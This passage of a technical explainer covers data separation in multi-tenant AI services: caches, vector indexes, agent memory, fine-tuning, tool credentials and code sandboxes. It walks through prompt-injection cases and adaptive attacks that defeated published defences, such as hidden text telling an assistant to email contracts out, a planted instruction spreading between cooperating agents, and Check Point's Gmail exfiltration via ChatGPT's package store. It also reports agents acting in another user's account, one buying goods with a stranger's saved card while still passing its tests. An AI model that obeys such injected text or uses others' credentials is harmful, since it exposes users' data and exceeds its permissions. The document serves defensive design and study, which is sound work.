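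A similarity threshold can't separate users who type the same words, so the service has to restrict the search to entries with the same tenant, permissions and model version before it compares embeddings. It should also require order numbers, names and dates to match exactly, since changing one digit may hardly change an embedding. Answers based on personal data are often not worth caching, because few people can properly reuse them. General help texts are better candidates, provided the model wrote them without access to private data.

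### The reports of June 2026

On 5 June 2026, users of Anthropic's programming interface said it had sent them replies to other people's prompts. 新智元's *突发！Claude大面积宕机，用户竟收到“别人的对话* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a screenshot showing an unfamiliar task, an article about sport in Colombia. TechRound quotes a widely noticed post by Moritz Wallawitsch, who wrote that "their API is leaking customer data".

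Five Anthropic models had elevated errors between 15:08 and 18:27 UTC that day, according to the company's incident report, which is summarised in VPNCentral's *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June 5 Service Disruption* (2026). Anthropic did not mention any exposure of customer data in the report. TechRound reports that the company was investigating the claim.

cside's *AI API security* (2026), from a company that sells browser security, calls the public evidence consistent with a leak but unconfirmed. It compares the symptoms with the ChatGPT fault of 2023. That comparison shows a possible cause, but nobody outside Anthropic could inspect the connections or caches. These accounts don't establish whether any reply contained another customer's data, or how many customers would have been affected.

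The label "elevated errors" doesn't show whether there was a leak, since Cloudflare used a similar label for the GLM-5.3 leak. Unrelated text can also appear without a leak. If a fault deletes the prompt, the model may start from a more or less random token and write a coherent article that nobody requested. Or a customer's own program may mix up the replies to two of its requests.

A separate report about ChatGPT shows how hard it is to tell from outside whether a system has exposed another user's data. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes receiving what looked like a stranger's medical data during normal use. OpenAI's bug bounty programme first closed the report as "not reproducible". The programme later reopened the case, and OpenAI fixed an underlying issue that "occurred only in narrow conditions" and paid $2,000. Uzonyi writes in the summary that OpenAI confirmed the data was real,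 but writes in the chronology that OpenAI did not confirm this. The reward shows that there was a fault, but not that the medical data belonged to a real person.

Uzonyi recommends that providers compare suspicious text with their own records before closing such a report. Repeating the prompt is a poor test because a mix-up may depend on what another customer was doing at that moment. A provider that has kept these records can search other customers' requests and replies from the same period for the text. A distinctive passage found there but not in the recipient's own data would be strong evidence of a leak. Providers that delete prompts immediately for privacy can't run this search, but they can still record request numbers and the owner of each cached item, which may show that a reply went to the wrong user.

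## Keeping documents and memories separate

A document assistant searches files much as a semantic cache searches old questions. The service splits each uploaded file into passages and stores their embeddings in an index. It then finds the passages whose embeddings are nearest to that of the dispatcher's question and copies them into the prompt.

Comparing a question with every vector is slow in a large collection, so most services search approximately. HNSW, a widely used method, links each vector to some of its near neighbours. The search starts at one vector, follows links toward vectors closer to the question and keeps a list of the best candidates so far, often around 100. It can miss some of the nearest vectors, and the share it finds is called recall.

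The search looks only for similar meaning, regardless of who owns the text. Suppose the dispatcher asks, "How much notice do we have to give to leave the Rotterdam warehouse?" If the law firm has negotiated another client's warehouse lease in Rotterdam, the notice clause in that lease may match the question more closely than anything in the freight company's files. A search that returns that clause has worked correctly. As with the semantic cache, a stricter threshold doesn't help, and here it would even drop the freight company's weaker matches while keeping the law firm's clause.

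### Three layouts for an index

The service can give each tenant a separate index, give each tenant a section within one index, or store all passages together and label each with its owner. The tenant numbers below are rough guides, since limits differ between products.

| Layout | If a developer forgets to specify the tenant | Main cost | Number of tenants it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate index | The search fails, because the request names no index | Fixed memory and upkeep for each index | Tens to hundreds |
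| Separate section | An error, an empty result or everyone's passages, depending on the product | Limits on the number of sections | Thousands or more |
| Owner label | Everyone's passages | Slower or less accurate search for small tenants | Any number |

If each separate index needed 20 megabytes of fixed overhead, the indexes for 10,000 tenants would take up 200 gigabytes before anyone stored a document. The documents take up about the same space in all three layouts, because tenants rarely have files in common.

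A wrong tenant number is as harmful in a separate index as in a shared one, so the application still has to take the number from the verified credential. It should also send every search through one function that adds the tenant number, so developers only have to include it in one place.

Very small tenants may not need HNSW. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) reports that comparing the question with every vector was faster for groups of up to roughly 3,000 vectors. A service could therefore keep a small law firm's passages in their own section and scan them all.

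### Filtering before or after the search

With owner labels, the service can remove other tenants' passages before or after it looks for the nearest ones. Filtering afterwards is easy to add to an existing search, but it often leaves nothing. Suppose the freight company owns 1% of the vectors, and ownership is unrelated to similarity. The top 10 results then contain on average

10 × 0.01 = 0.1 of its passages

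and the probability that they contain none is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

In about nine out of ten searches, the dispatcher gets no documents, even if the company has a file that answers the question. The model may then answer from general knowledge.

In practice, a document's owner and its similarity to a question are related. A question about freight will mostly match freight documents, which helps if the dispatcher's company is the only freight company on the service. If 50 competitors also use the service, most of the results will be their documents.

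The service can fetch more results and filter those, but it would need nearly 1,600 to have a 95% chance of finding ten of the company's own. Han and colleagues model this extra work with an inflation factor:

λ = vectors in the index / vectors in the index that the user may read

At 1%, λ is 100, so a search that normally keeps 100 candidates has to keep 10,000.

Filtering after the search also spreads other parties' data through the system. In the example, the search returns 99 passages belonging to others for every one the company owns. If the application does the filtering, all these passages go through its memory and may end up in error reports or in a second model that re-ranks the results. The number of results left can also be a side channel. If a search for a secret takeover normally returns ten sources and now returns two, the user can guess that somebody else has documents about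 it.

PostgreSQL's row-level security, the database rule from the previous section, keeps other users' rows from leaving the database. But with vector search it can still filter results after the search, as *HONEYBEE* (2025) describes, so the application may receive too few results.

Filtering first avoids both problems, but it is harder to combine with HNSW. If each vector has 32 links and the tenant owns 1% of the vectors, on average only 0.32 of a vector's links lead to another vector the tenant owns. A search that used only those links would soon get stuck. Some engines therefore search through other tenants' vectors without returning them, while others add more links or scan the tenant's vectors directly. For a tenant with 10,000 vectors in an index of a million, a direct scan is quick and has perfect recall.

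Whichever method the service uses, it should record what each search was allowed to reach. OWASP recommends logging the tenant, the filters and the identifiers of the passages that entered the prompt, so investigators can later check whether a search crossed a boundary. It advises against logging the passages themselves, because they could then leak from the log as well.

### Speed and accuracy with overlapping permissions

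Separate sections work well for keeping tenants apart, but permissions inside one tenant overlap. At the law firm, partners may read everything, solicitors may read their own cases but no other cases, and all staff may read the holiday rules. A separate index for each role would store the holiday rules many times. In Han and colleagues' three test collections, this layout took 5.3 to 15.1 times the original storage.

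HONEYBEE copies some passages into several partitions and leaves others in shared ones, within a storage limit. In tests with a million Wikipedia paragraphs, 1,000 invented users and 100 roles, it answered up to 13.5 times faster than row-level security while using 1.24 times the memory. The benefit depended on how much each user could read. When users had up to nine roles and could read 28.5% of the documents on average, even a separate partition for each role was hardly faster than row-level security.

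Han and colleagues' system, VEDA, first groups passages by exactly which roles may read them, then copies or merges groups. A search starts in the groups that the user may read completely. VEDA widens its search of a partly readable group only if that group could contain a closer match than the tenth-best result so far. With about 10% extra storage, VEDA was 9 to 43 times faster than HONEYBEE on average, depending on the collection.

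The methods differed most in accuracy when a question resembled documents the user could not read. On a collection of a million image vectors, VEDA still found at least 99% of the true top 10 matches. A single index with filtering after the search found 90% to 93%, and ACORN-1, which filters during the search, found less than 40%. Missing a document is also a serious failure, for example when a doctor doesn't see a note about an allergy.

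Both projects used computer-generated permissions, and Han and colleagues ran 100 queries per test on an Apple M4 Max, so speeds may differ on a busy service. Partitions are not always the better choice. VEDA switches to one index with a filter when a user is allowed to read more than 80% of a collection.

### Permissions that change and documents that tenants share

An owner label is a copy of a permission, so it can go out of date. Suppose a solicitor leaves a case at 9 a.m., and the index copies permissions from the firm's document system every midnight. For the next 15 hours, the solicitor can't open the case files but can still ask the assistant what they contain. The service should process withdrawals of access before grants, because a delay in granting access is only annoying.

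Labelling passages with a group, such as "case 881", works better than listing people. The service looks up the solicitor's current groups at each search, so removing one membership takes effect immediately for every passage. If the firm changes the permissions of the document itself, each passage needs a new label, and a long contract can have hundreds. As a second check, the service can check the final ten results against the document system before adding them to the prompt. This check also comes after the search, but the earlier filter has already removed other tenants' passages.

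Neither measure removes text the assistant has already quoted, which stays in the solicitor's session history. The service therefore has to record which documents each session used and remove their text from that history when access ends.

Sometimes two tenants should both see a document, such as a contract that the law firm drafts for the freight company. Copying it into both sections is simple, but each later correction or withdrawal must then be made in both. The service can instead keep shared documents in a third section. When either company sends a query, the service searches that company's own section and the shared one, then merges the results by similarity. Either company could place hidden instructions in a shared document, so sharing also lets one tenant influence the other's prompts.

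The provider's help pages can have a label that lets everyone see them. A document with no label should be visible to nobody, because otherwise a failed upload could expose a private file to every user.

### Recovering text from vectors

*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) warns that a company that deletes its documents but keeps their vectors may still hold recoverable text. The company might believe it no longer stores the text, because a vector looks like a meaningless list of numbers.

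In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues recovered texts from their embedding vectors with a method called Vec2Text. One model guesses the text from its vector. The method then computes the guess's vector, and a second model uses the difference between the two vectors to correct the guess. After one correction, most of the words were right, but none of the 32-token test texts was recovered exactly. After many rounds of correction, Vec2Text recovered 92% of the texts exactly.

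That result applies to short passages and one open embedding model, for which the researchers had trained their own recovery models. Longer passages are harder to recover word for word. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents a method that works without training a recovery model for each embedding model. It recovers the main meaning, which may be enough to reveal a diagnosis or a company takeover.

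Some defences are weaker than they look. One proposal multiplies every vector by a secret number s. But *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that dividing each vector by its length undoes this:

(s × e) / |s × e| = e / |e| for any s > 0

The direction of the vector e contains the meaning, and the multiplication doesn't change it. Adding random noise does make recovery harder, but enough noise also makes the search less accurate. It is safer to give vectors the same access rules, encryption and deletion dates as the text. There is also little reason for a search interface to return vectors to users.

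### Memories that reach the wrong user

Many assistants keep notes between sessions, such as a user's preferences or the steps that solved an earlier task. The service usually stores these memories in a vector index and adds the nearest ones to later prompts. Sharing them can save work, since an assistant needn't start again if a colleague's assistant has already worked out how to correct a customs form. But a pooled memory has all the problems of a pooled document index, and the model writes much of what the memory contains.

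*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested whether an ordinary user could extract other people's entries from an agent's memory. The researchers gave two GPT-4o agents, one for hospital records and one for online shopping, 200 stored user queries each. They sent 30 prompts asking the agents to return the earlier examples, which revealed 50 queries from the hospital agent and 26 from the shopping agent. Each prompt could reveal only the three or four memories that the search had added to it, so more prompts would reveal more. If the service searched only the user's own memories, the same prompts would return nothing new to that user.

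#### Another user's password

Users' memories can also mix without an attacker. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 763 logins from 99 simulated users into one memory. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, another user's login was among the five memories retrieved. Across 54 combinations of note styles, search methods and result counts, this figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%. Only separating the memory by user brought it to zero.

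The agents rarely used these logins. In 60 tasks with ordinary notes, one model never acted in another user's account, but it did so three times when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user. In a stress test, the user's own login was missing and the memory contained a single login, which belonged to another user but was presented as the current user's. Seven models used that login in 80% to 94% of runs. One agent bought earbuds with another user's saved card and still passed all nine of the task's official tests, which didn't check whose account was used.

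Naming the owner in each note cut misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1. A wrong name brought much of the misuse back, so the software has to fill in the name from the verified login. Even a correct name leaves the password in the prompt, where the model can repeat it and logs can store it, so passwords don't belong in memory notes at all. Owner names therefore don't replace a filter, but they are useful inside a team that shares a memory on purpose.

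#### One user's habits in another's answer

Notes can cause errors even when nobody intends harm. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a hospital assistant that "last year" means the past 12 months. The assistant stores this, and a later user who means the calendar year gets the wrong patient count. In tests with GPT-4o on two hospital databases and a simulated Slack workspace, such notes changed 57% to 71% of later answers. The researchers wrote the notes to conflict with related tasks that the assistant had solved correctly without them, so errors should be much rarer in everyday use.

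They also had a language model remove personal conventions from each note before saving it. In the Slack workspace, which stored only conversation, this cut the failure rate from 57% to 6%. In the two hospital databases, the rate fell only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41%. Those memories also contained program code, which still applied the conventions after the model had removed the explanations. In the database where the rate was 71% without cleaning, 98% of those failures were wrong answers rather than visible errors.

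#### Who decides what to share

Asking the model to judge what each user may see is unreliable. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) found that even leading models failed to reliably restrict information to authorised users. People also disagree about what is private. The test in *Who Remembers What?* (2026) uses each person's survey answers, so the same kind of fact can be private for one user and not for another.

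Ordinary software can enforce ownership more reliably. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports experiments with invented users in which separate stores, a filter by owner, and an ownership check on the retrieved text each blocked disclosure from a pooled memory. These measures protect only the path from the store to the prompt. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) shows that an outside tool can still collect the memories that an agent passes to it.

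The rule also has to cover every route to a memory. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service that some of them help run. They divided agents within one tenant into four groups and planted secrets in each. Of 164 searches that should have found nothing, 72 returned another group's secret. Agents could also fetch another group's memory directly by its number, because the code checked the tenant but not the group. The provider fixed direct fetching the next day, and the service denied all 36 forbidden requests in a repeat test. Margalit and colleagues report that isolation between tenants held, but they ran all their experiments from a single tenant, so they hardly tested it.

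Assistants often condense old notes into summaries. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) found that deleting the original notes is not enough to erase a memory while those summaries remain. Each summary therefore needs a record of its source notes and their owners.

### Models trained on several tenants' data

A provider can also fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on new examples. If the examples come from several tenants, no filter can separate them afterwards. Each training step changes the weights θ by an amount that depends on all the examples in a batch:

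θ ← θ − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

Here η is the step size, and gᵢ is the change in the weights that would most increase the model's error on example i. If g₁ comes from the freight company and g₂ from the law firm, the model stores only their sum. None of the resulting numbers belongs to one company, so none can be labeled with a single owner.

Most training examples affect a model only slightly, but models can memorise rare or repeated passages and reproduce them for any user. Telling the model to keep the law firm's contracts secret doesn't remove them from the weights. If the firm leaves the service, the only sure way to remove its influence is to retrain from a version of the model that never included its data. Training with differential privacy adds noise to limit how much any single example can affect the model. This reduces the risk but usually makes the model less accurate, and it gives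 much less protection to a fact that appears in hundreds of the firm's documents.

#### A separate adapter for each tenant

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the engine adds to a shared model. In the common method called LoRA, the engine replaces a weight matrix W with

W + BA

where B and A are two narrow matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 16, B and A together contain 131,072, or 0.8% as many. Training changes only B and A, so the freight company's examples never affect the law firm's adapter.

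For a model with 8 billion parameters, such an adapter might take up 84 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for a full copy of the model. A thousand tenants would need 84 gigabytes of adapters instead of 16 terabytes of models. Deleting a tenant's adapter also removes the effects of that training.

The engine still has to choose the right adapter for each request, even when a batch contains requests from several tenants. An adapter can change a prompt's keys and values, so the prefix cache must not reuse blocks between adapters. Separate adapters can't keep tenants' contracts apart if the provider has already trained the shared model on all of them.

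An adapter doesn't separate people within a tenant either. If the freight company trains one on its salary files, a driver and a finance manager will both use a model that has learned from those files.

#### Training only on what everyone may see

The provider can instead train one model on material that every user may read, such as public manuals and invented examples of good answers. This needs no adapters, and the model can't reveal a private file because it wasn't trained on any. The model can learn the format of a delivery report this way, but not the freight company's routes or customers. The service can supply those through retrieval, which can check the user's permission for every question.

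Keeping documents in an index with access labels is usually the better choice for facts, which change often and may have different readers. A separate adapter makes more sense for a style or skill that appears only in a tenant's own documents, such as the way a law firm drafts its contracts. The firm should then train the adapter only on documents that all its users may read. If the firm later restricts one of those documents, it can correct the label in the index within seconds, but it has to retrain the adapter.

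## Assistants that use tools and run code

Retrieval and memory only add text to a prompt, while tools let an assistant act on that text, for example by searching the order system, sending an email or running a program it has written. The assistant acts with the access rights the application gives it, which are often broader than the user's own.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software. The compiler was allowed to write to a system folder that held its usage statistics and the billing file. Users had no access to that folder, but they could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output. One user entered the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The operating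 system had checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to the file, but not whether the user was.

An AI assistant is easier to confuse than a compiler because any text in its prompt can work as a request. In prompt injection, the model wrongly treats text in a prompt or document as an instruction and follows it. The attack is indirect if the text arrives in a file, web page or email that the user has asked the assistant to read, and the attacker then doesn't need an account on the service.

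### The same attack with two credentials

Suppose a haulier shares a delivery schedule with the freight company, and the dispatcher asks the assistant to summarise it. The file also contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to find the law firm's contracts and email them to an outside address. The assistant has tools for searching records and sending email.

Many applications connect all their tools through a shared service account, which belongs to the application rather than to a person. This is convenient, because developers manage a single password and the tools also work overnight, when nobody is logged in. The alternative is to pass on a limited credential for the user who made the request. The attack goes differently in the two cases:

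| Step | Shared service account | Dispatcher's own limited credential |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads the schedule | The hidden text enters the prompt | The hidden text enters the prompt |
| The model requests a search of the law firm's contracts | The application attaches an account that can read every tenant's records | The application attaches a credential for reading the freight company's orders |
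| The records system checks the credential | It allows the search and returns the contracts | It refuses the search |
| The model requests an email to the outside address | The application sends the contracts | The application refuses, because the credential doesn't cover email |
| The dispatcher reads the reply | A normal summary | A normal summary, perhaps with a note about a failed search |

The model makes the same mistake both times. With the shared account, nothing in the search request shows that it came from a haulier's file, so the request passes every check.

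The limited credential protects the law firm completely in this example, but it protects the freight company less well. If the hidden text asked for the freight company's own orders, the search would succeed, because the dispatcher is allowed to read them. The data would then stay inside the company only because the credential does not allow sending email, and many dispatchers need email for their work.

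An attacker can do a lot without exceeding one user's permissions. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot in which a malicious document opened a live channel into the victim's session. The attacker could then send prompts, read the replies and decide what to ask next.

### Why filters cannot settle the question

Databases had a similar problem, because they could run users' text as commands. Developers largely solved it by sending the query and the user's values separately, so a value can never become part of the query. A language model, however, receives instructions and documents as one sequence of tokens. Encoding user text as ordinary tokens prevents forged control tokens, but an instruction in plain English can work without them.

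A filter that inspects the text can't fully make up for this. "Please send the contract to the address below" is an instruction if the dispatcher types it, but only part of the text if it appears in a letter the dispatcher wants summarised. Because the words are the same, the filter would need information about who wrote them and what the user wants. OpenAI considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved, according to *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim's Session* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

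Many published defences nevertheless reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 of them, some against prompt injection and some against users who try to get harmful answers. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks. Software or a person proposes a text, observes how the system responds, changes the text and tries again. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. The results against prompt injection included these:

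| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted parts | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the document | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detect suspicious text with a separate classifier | Above 90% |
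| PIGuard | Detects suspicious text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again with a harmless request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test for assistants with tools, and the reported figure for MetaSecAlign was 2%. A defence can do very well against known attacks and still fail against somebody who adapts the attack text to that defence.

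The high rates do not predict how often a real attacker would succeed. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take, and they assumed the attacker had large computing resources. When they attacked the detectors, their software also received each detector's confidence score, which an outsider seldom sees. But their competition with more than 500 human participants suggests that attackers can succeed without that score. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded in every one with only limited feedback, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

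Newer models resist the standard attacks fairly well. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) extended AgentDojo to groups of cooperating agents and tested five models. Without any defence, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded. This rate is hard to compare with the figures above because the models, tasks and attacks differ, but it is still high for security purposes. If each attempt succeeded independently with that probability, an attacker who sent ten documents would have about a 75% chance of at least one success.

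Filters are still worth using against casual attackers, who mostly copy texts that others have published. Suppose 1,000 copied attacks reach a service each month and 129 would succeed. If a detector recognised 90% of those 129, about 13 would still get through. Nasr and colleagues call detectors useful but limited for this reason. A stricter detector would soon block honest mail too, because some of the successful texts read like routine office notices.

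A filter is dangerous when a provider uses it to justify a service account with broad access. An attacker may get past the filter by rewording the text, but rewording doesn't weaken a check that compares a record's tenant with the user's credential.

### Checks outside the model

The application can enforce many limits in ordinary code between the model's tool request and the tool. For a tool that looks up an order, the code might look like this:

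```python
def get_order(args, login):
    number = check_order_number(args["order"])
    order = orders.find(number, tenant=login.tenant)
    if order is None or not login.may_read(order):
        return "not found"
    return order
```

The model supplies only `args`. The tenant comes from the dispatcher's verified login, so hidden text can change the order number but not the tenant. The code also checks the order number's format and whether this dispatcher is allowed to read the order.

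These checks work best for narrow tools. If a tool accepts any database query, the application has to work out what each query will return before deciding whether to allow it. It is easier to offer ten single-purpose tools and use the database's row-level access rules as a second barrier.

Tools that send data need a check on the destination as well. The freight company could let the assistant email addresses in the company's contact list and require it to ask the dispatcher before emailing any other. A tool that opens web pages needs the same check because it can also send data. An attacker who runs a website can see the address of every page that visitors request, and that address can contain stolen text.

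Asking the user for approval is a common safeguard. Gaire and colleagues describe it as the primary and often the only defence in the Model Context Protocol. It works better when the request shows exactly what the assistant is about to do. If an attacker tricks the assistant into emailing them a contract, the user can easily spot the theft when the request shows the recipient and the attachment, but has little chance when it only asks "Allow the assistant to use email?" People also stop reading requests if they have to approve fifty a day, so the application should ask only about actions that could do real harm.

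#### Short-lived, delegated credentials

With delegation, the application exchanges the dispatcher's login for a narrower credential and gives that to the tool. OAuth, a widely used standard for access rights, supports this. Such a credential could read:

- user: dispatcher
- tenant: 12
- permitted action: read orders
- valid for: 5 minutes

A thief who copied this credential could read the freight company's orders for at most five minutes. A stolen service account password that the provider changes every 90 days could work for up to 90 days, and for every tenant. If the model follows a hidden instruction at once, the credential is still valid, so only the narrow list of permitted actions limits the damage.

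The credential should also stay out of the prompt and out of any code the model writes. Cloudflare (2026) offers a proxy that forwards requests from code running in a sandbox, an isolated environment for untrusted programs. The proxy adds the credential after a request leaves the sandbox, so the code never holds it. The code can still use the credential through the proxy while it runs, so the proxy has to check where each request goes and what it does.

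### Planning before reading the document

Even when an assistant has only narrow tools, a hidden instruction can determine which ones it uses. CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) prevents this by fixing the sequence of actions before any model reads the document. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL divides the work. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.

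Suppose the dispatcher writes, "Email the new delivery date in this schedule to the warehouse." The planning model might produce this program:

```python
schedule = read_file("schedule")
date = extract(schedule, "new delivery date")
send_email("warehouse@freight.example", date)
```

The quarantined model carries out `extract`, and the interpreter stores its answer in `date` without showing it to the planning model. The hidden text may change the date, but it can't add a search for contracts or a second email.

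Fixing the plan is not enough if the dispatcher writes, "Email the date to the contact named in the schedule." The planned actions are then harmless, but the document supplies the recipient. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. When a program combines two values a and b into a new value v, a cautious rule is

sources(v) = sources(a) ∪ sources(b)

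readers(v) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

A value computed from a and b has all the sources of both, but only people who may read both a and b may read it. If everyone may read a price list but only the dispatcher and a manager may read an order, only those two may read a summary of both. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy to the source and reader labels. An email policy could require that the recipient be allowed to read the content, which would stop the assistant from emailing this summary to the haulier.

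#### The security claim and its cost

CaMeL's central claim is that it provides control-flow integrity, which Peters-Gill and colleagues define as confining an agent to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can affect which of the plan's existing branches the agent follows, but it can't add new ones. Text hidden in that data can't add branches however persuasive it is, because the model that writes the plan never sees it.

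The claim doesn't cover false information. If the haulier's file gives the wrong date, the warehouse receives the wrong date. The claim also depends on the provider's policies, since a policy that allows emails to anyone would permit a theft that fits the plan.

*Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) reports that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. CaMeL is poorly suited to some tasks, such as "Do everything on the to-do list in this file", because the file's contents would determine the actions, which CaMeL forbids. CaMeL also takes longer because it uses two models and an interpreter. *ToolFence* (2026), which proposes fine-grained permissions for tool calls, found that CaMeL was significantly slower than filters and protective prompts.

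A loss of seven percentage points is acceptable for an assistant that handles contracts or payments. CaMeL adds little to an assistant that only answers questions about public help pages, because that assistant has no private data to steal and no dangerous tools.

#### Several agents and longer rules

The guarantee can fail when protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent gave tasks to a database agent and a notification agent, with CaMeL protecting all three. They asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, and planted an instruction in the database to email the data elsewhere.

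The coordinating agent and the database agent followed their plans, but the coordinating agent then included the summary, with the planted instruction, in its message to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model read the instruction and added the email. The researchers also proved, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, that no such system of two or more agents keeps the guarantee if any tool returns untrusted data.

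Multi-CaMeL, an extension of CaMeL, sends trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In its developers' tests, it lowered the attack success rate to 0.0%, from 12.9% with no protection and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent alone. Anyone unaware of the remaining gap could have mistaken the 0.2% rate for near-perfect security. Multi-CaMeL solved fewer tasks than the unprotected system, but the difference was modest for the strongest models and tended to shrink as models improved.

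CaMeL checks its policies at each tool call, so it may discover a forbidden step only after a long task has nearly finished. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole plan before it starts. One of their rules says that a computer may be cut off from the network only with the approval of the incident response team:

Always(isolated(host) ⇒ approved(host))

Their software converts the plan into a map of all the paths it could take and searches for one that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it describes the path to the planning model, which can add the missing approval. The check treats loops cautiously and may reject some safe plans, but it runs before the plan touches any data.

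### The shared package store behind ChatGPT

Many assistants also write and run programs. If the dispatcher uploads a spreadsheet and asks for a chart, the model writes a few lines of Python and the service runs them. A provider has to treat this code as hostile, because users can request almost any program, and so can anyone who hides an instruction in the spreadsheet.

Services commonly run such code in containers. A container gives a program its own view of the files and the network, but the program shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with every other container on the machine.

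In September 2026, the security company Check Point showed that two ChatGPT accounts could exchange data although their containers were separate. Divya (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts* that the containers could not reach the internet or each other. But programs often need extra software packages, so OpenAI let all containers download them from one internal store. The containers' credentials also let them attach notes to the stored packages. A container working for one account could write text in these notes, which Check Point compared to a "shared clipboard", and a container working for another account could read it.

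The researchers combined this with prompt injection. They placed hidden instructions in a shared conversation, which a victim with a connected Gmail account then opened. While ChatGPT answered the victim's ordinary question, it also fetched a command from the package store, searched the victim's mailbox and left the result in the store for the attacker. The victim saw a normal answer, and the label "Talked to Gmail" appeared only after the search, when the victim could no longer refuse it.

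ChatGPT used the victim's own Gmail access here, so delegated credentials alone would not have prevented the theft. Any of three other measures would have broken the chain:

- container credentials that could only download packages
- a separate area of the store for each account
- a request for approval before the mailbox search

TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes only a demonstration by Check Point, although its headline suggests that outsiders read people's mail. OpenAI had shut down the store involved by the time the report appeared. TechRadar repeats Check Point's warning that other assistants may have the same design.

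ChatGPT's code environment had leaked in other ways before. In March, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) described a hidden path from the supposedly isolated containers to the public internet. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* reported that, until May 2024, all the custom versions of ChatGPT that a person used shared one container, although different users had separate containers. A custom version built by a stranger could therefore read or overwrite files that the user had given to another one. Separating users doesn't protect a program's files from an untrusted program that the same user runs.

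### Leftover disk data at Cloudflare

On 24 September 2026, Cloudflare (2026) disclosed that its container service could expose disk data from earlier workloads. Researchers at the security firm Accomplish had reported the flaw on 4 September. The flaw also affected Cloudflare Sandboxes, a product for running untrusted code, including code written by AI agents.

The cause resembled the problem of leftover data in GPU memory. The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Fixes Flaw That Let One Container Read Another Customer's Leftover Disk* (2026) explains that containers received disk space in 64-kilobyte blocks from a pool that all customers shared. The Linux software that manages such pools normally wipes a block before reusing it, but Cloudflare's settings skipped this step. If a new container wrote 4 kilobytes into a reused block, the other 60 kilobytes could still hold a previous customer's data.

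The researchers found leftover material in 18 of 24 tries, including databases, browser profiles and files with credentials. An attacker could not choose whose data to read, and the researchers did not show that they could alter another customer's live data. They say their scripts reported only counts and file formats, not contents.

Cloudflare first turned wiping back on, and on 14 September the researchers confirmed that their method no longer worked. However, old data remained in blocks that running containers already held and in cached container images, which new containers could inherit. Cloudflare therefore replaced every running container disk and cleared the caches, finishing on 19 September. An operator who changes such a setting also has to remove data left over from the old setting, even if the original method no longer works.

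Cloudflare found no sign in its records that anyone else had used the method. It did not say how far back those records went or when the unsafe setting began, so customers can't tell how long their data was at risk.

As with GPU memory, wiping is fast, taking about 33 microseconds per block at an assumed disk speed of 2 gigabytes a second. A provider can also encrypt each container's disk with a separate key and destroy the key when it deletes the container, which makes any leftover blocks unreadable.

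### Containers, virtual machines and separate hosts

A fault in the shared kernel, or in a privileged program that prepares containers, can let code escape to the host machine. From there it may reach every other container. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs, had several such flaws, and many AI services use it on their GPU servers.

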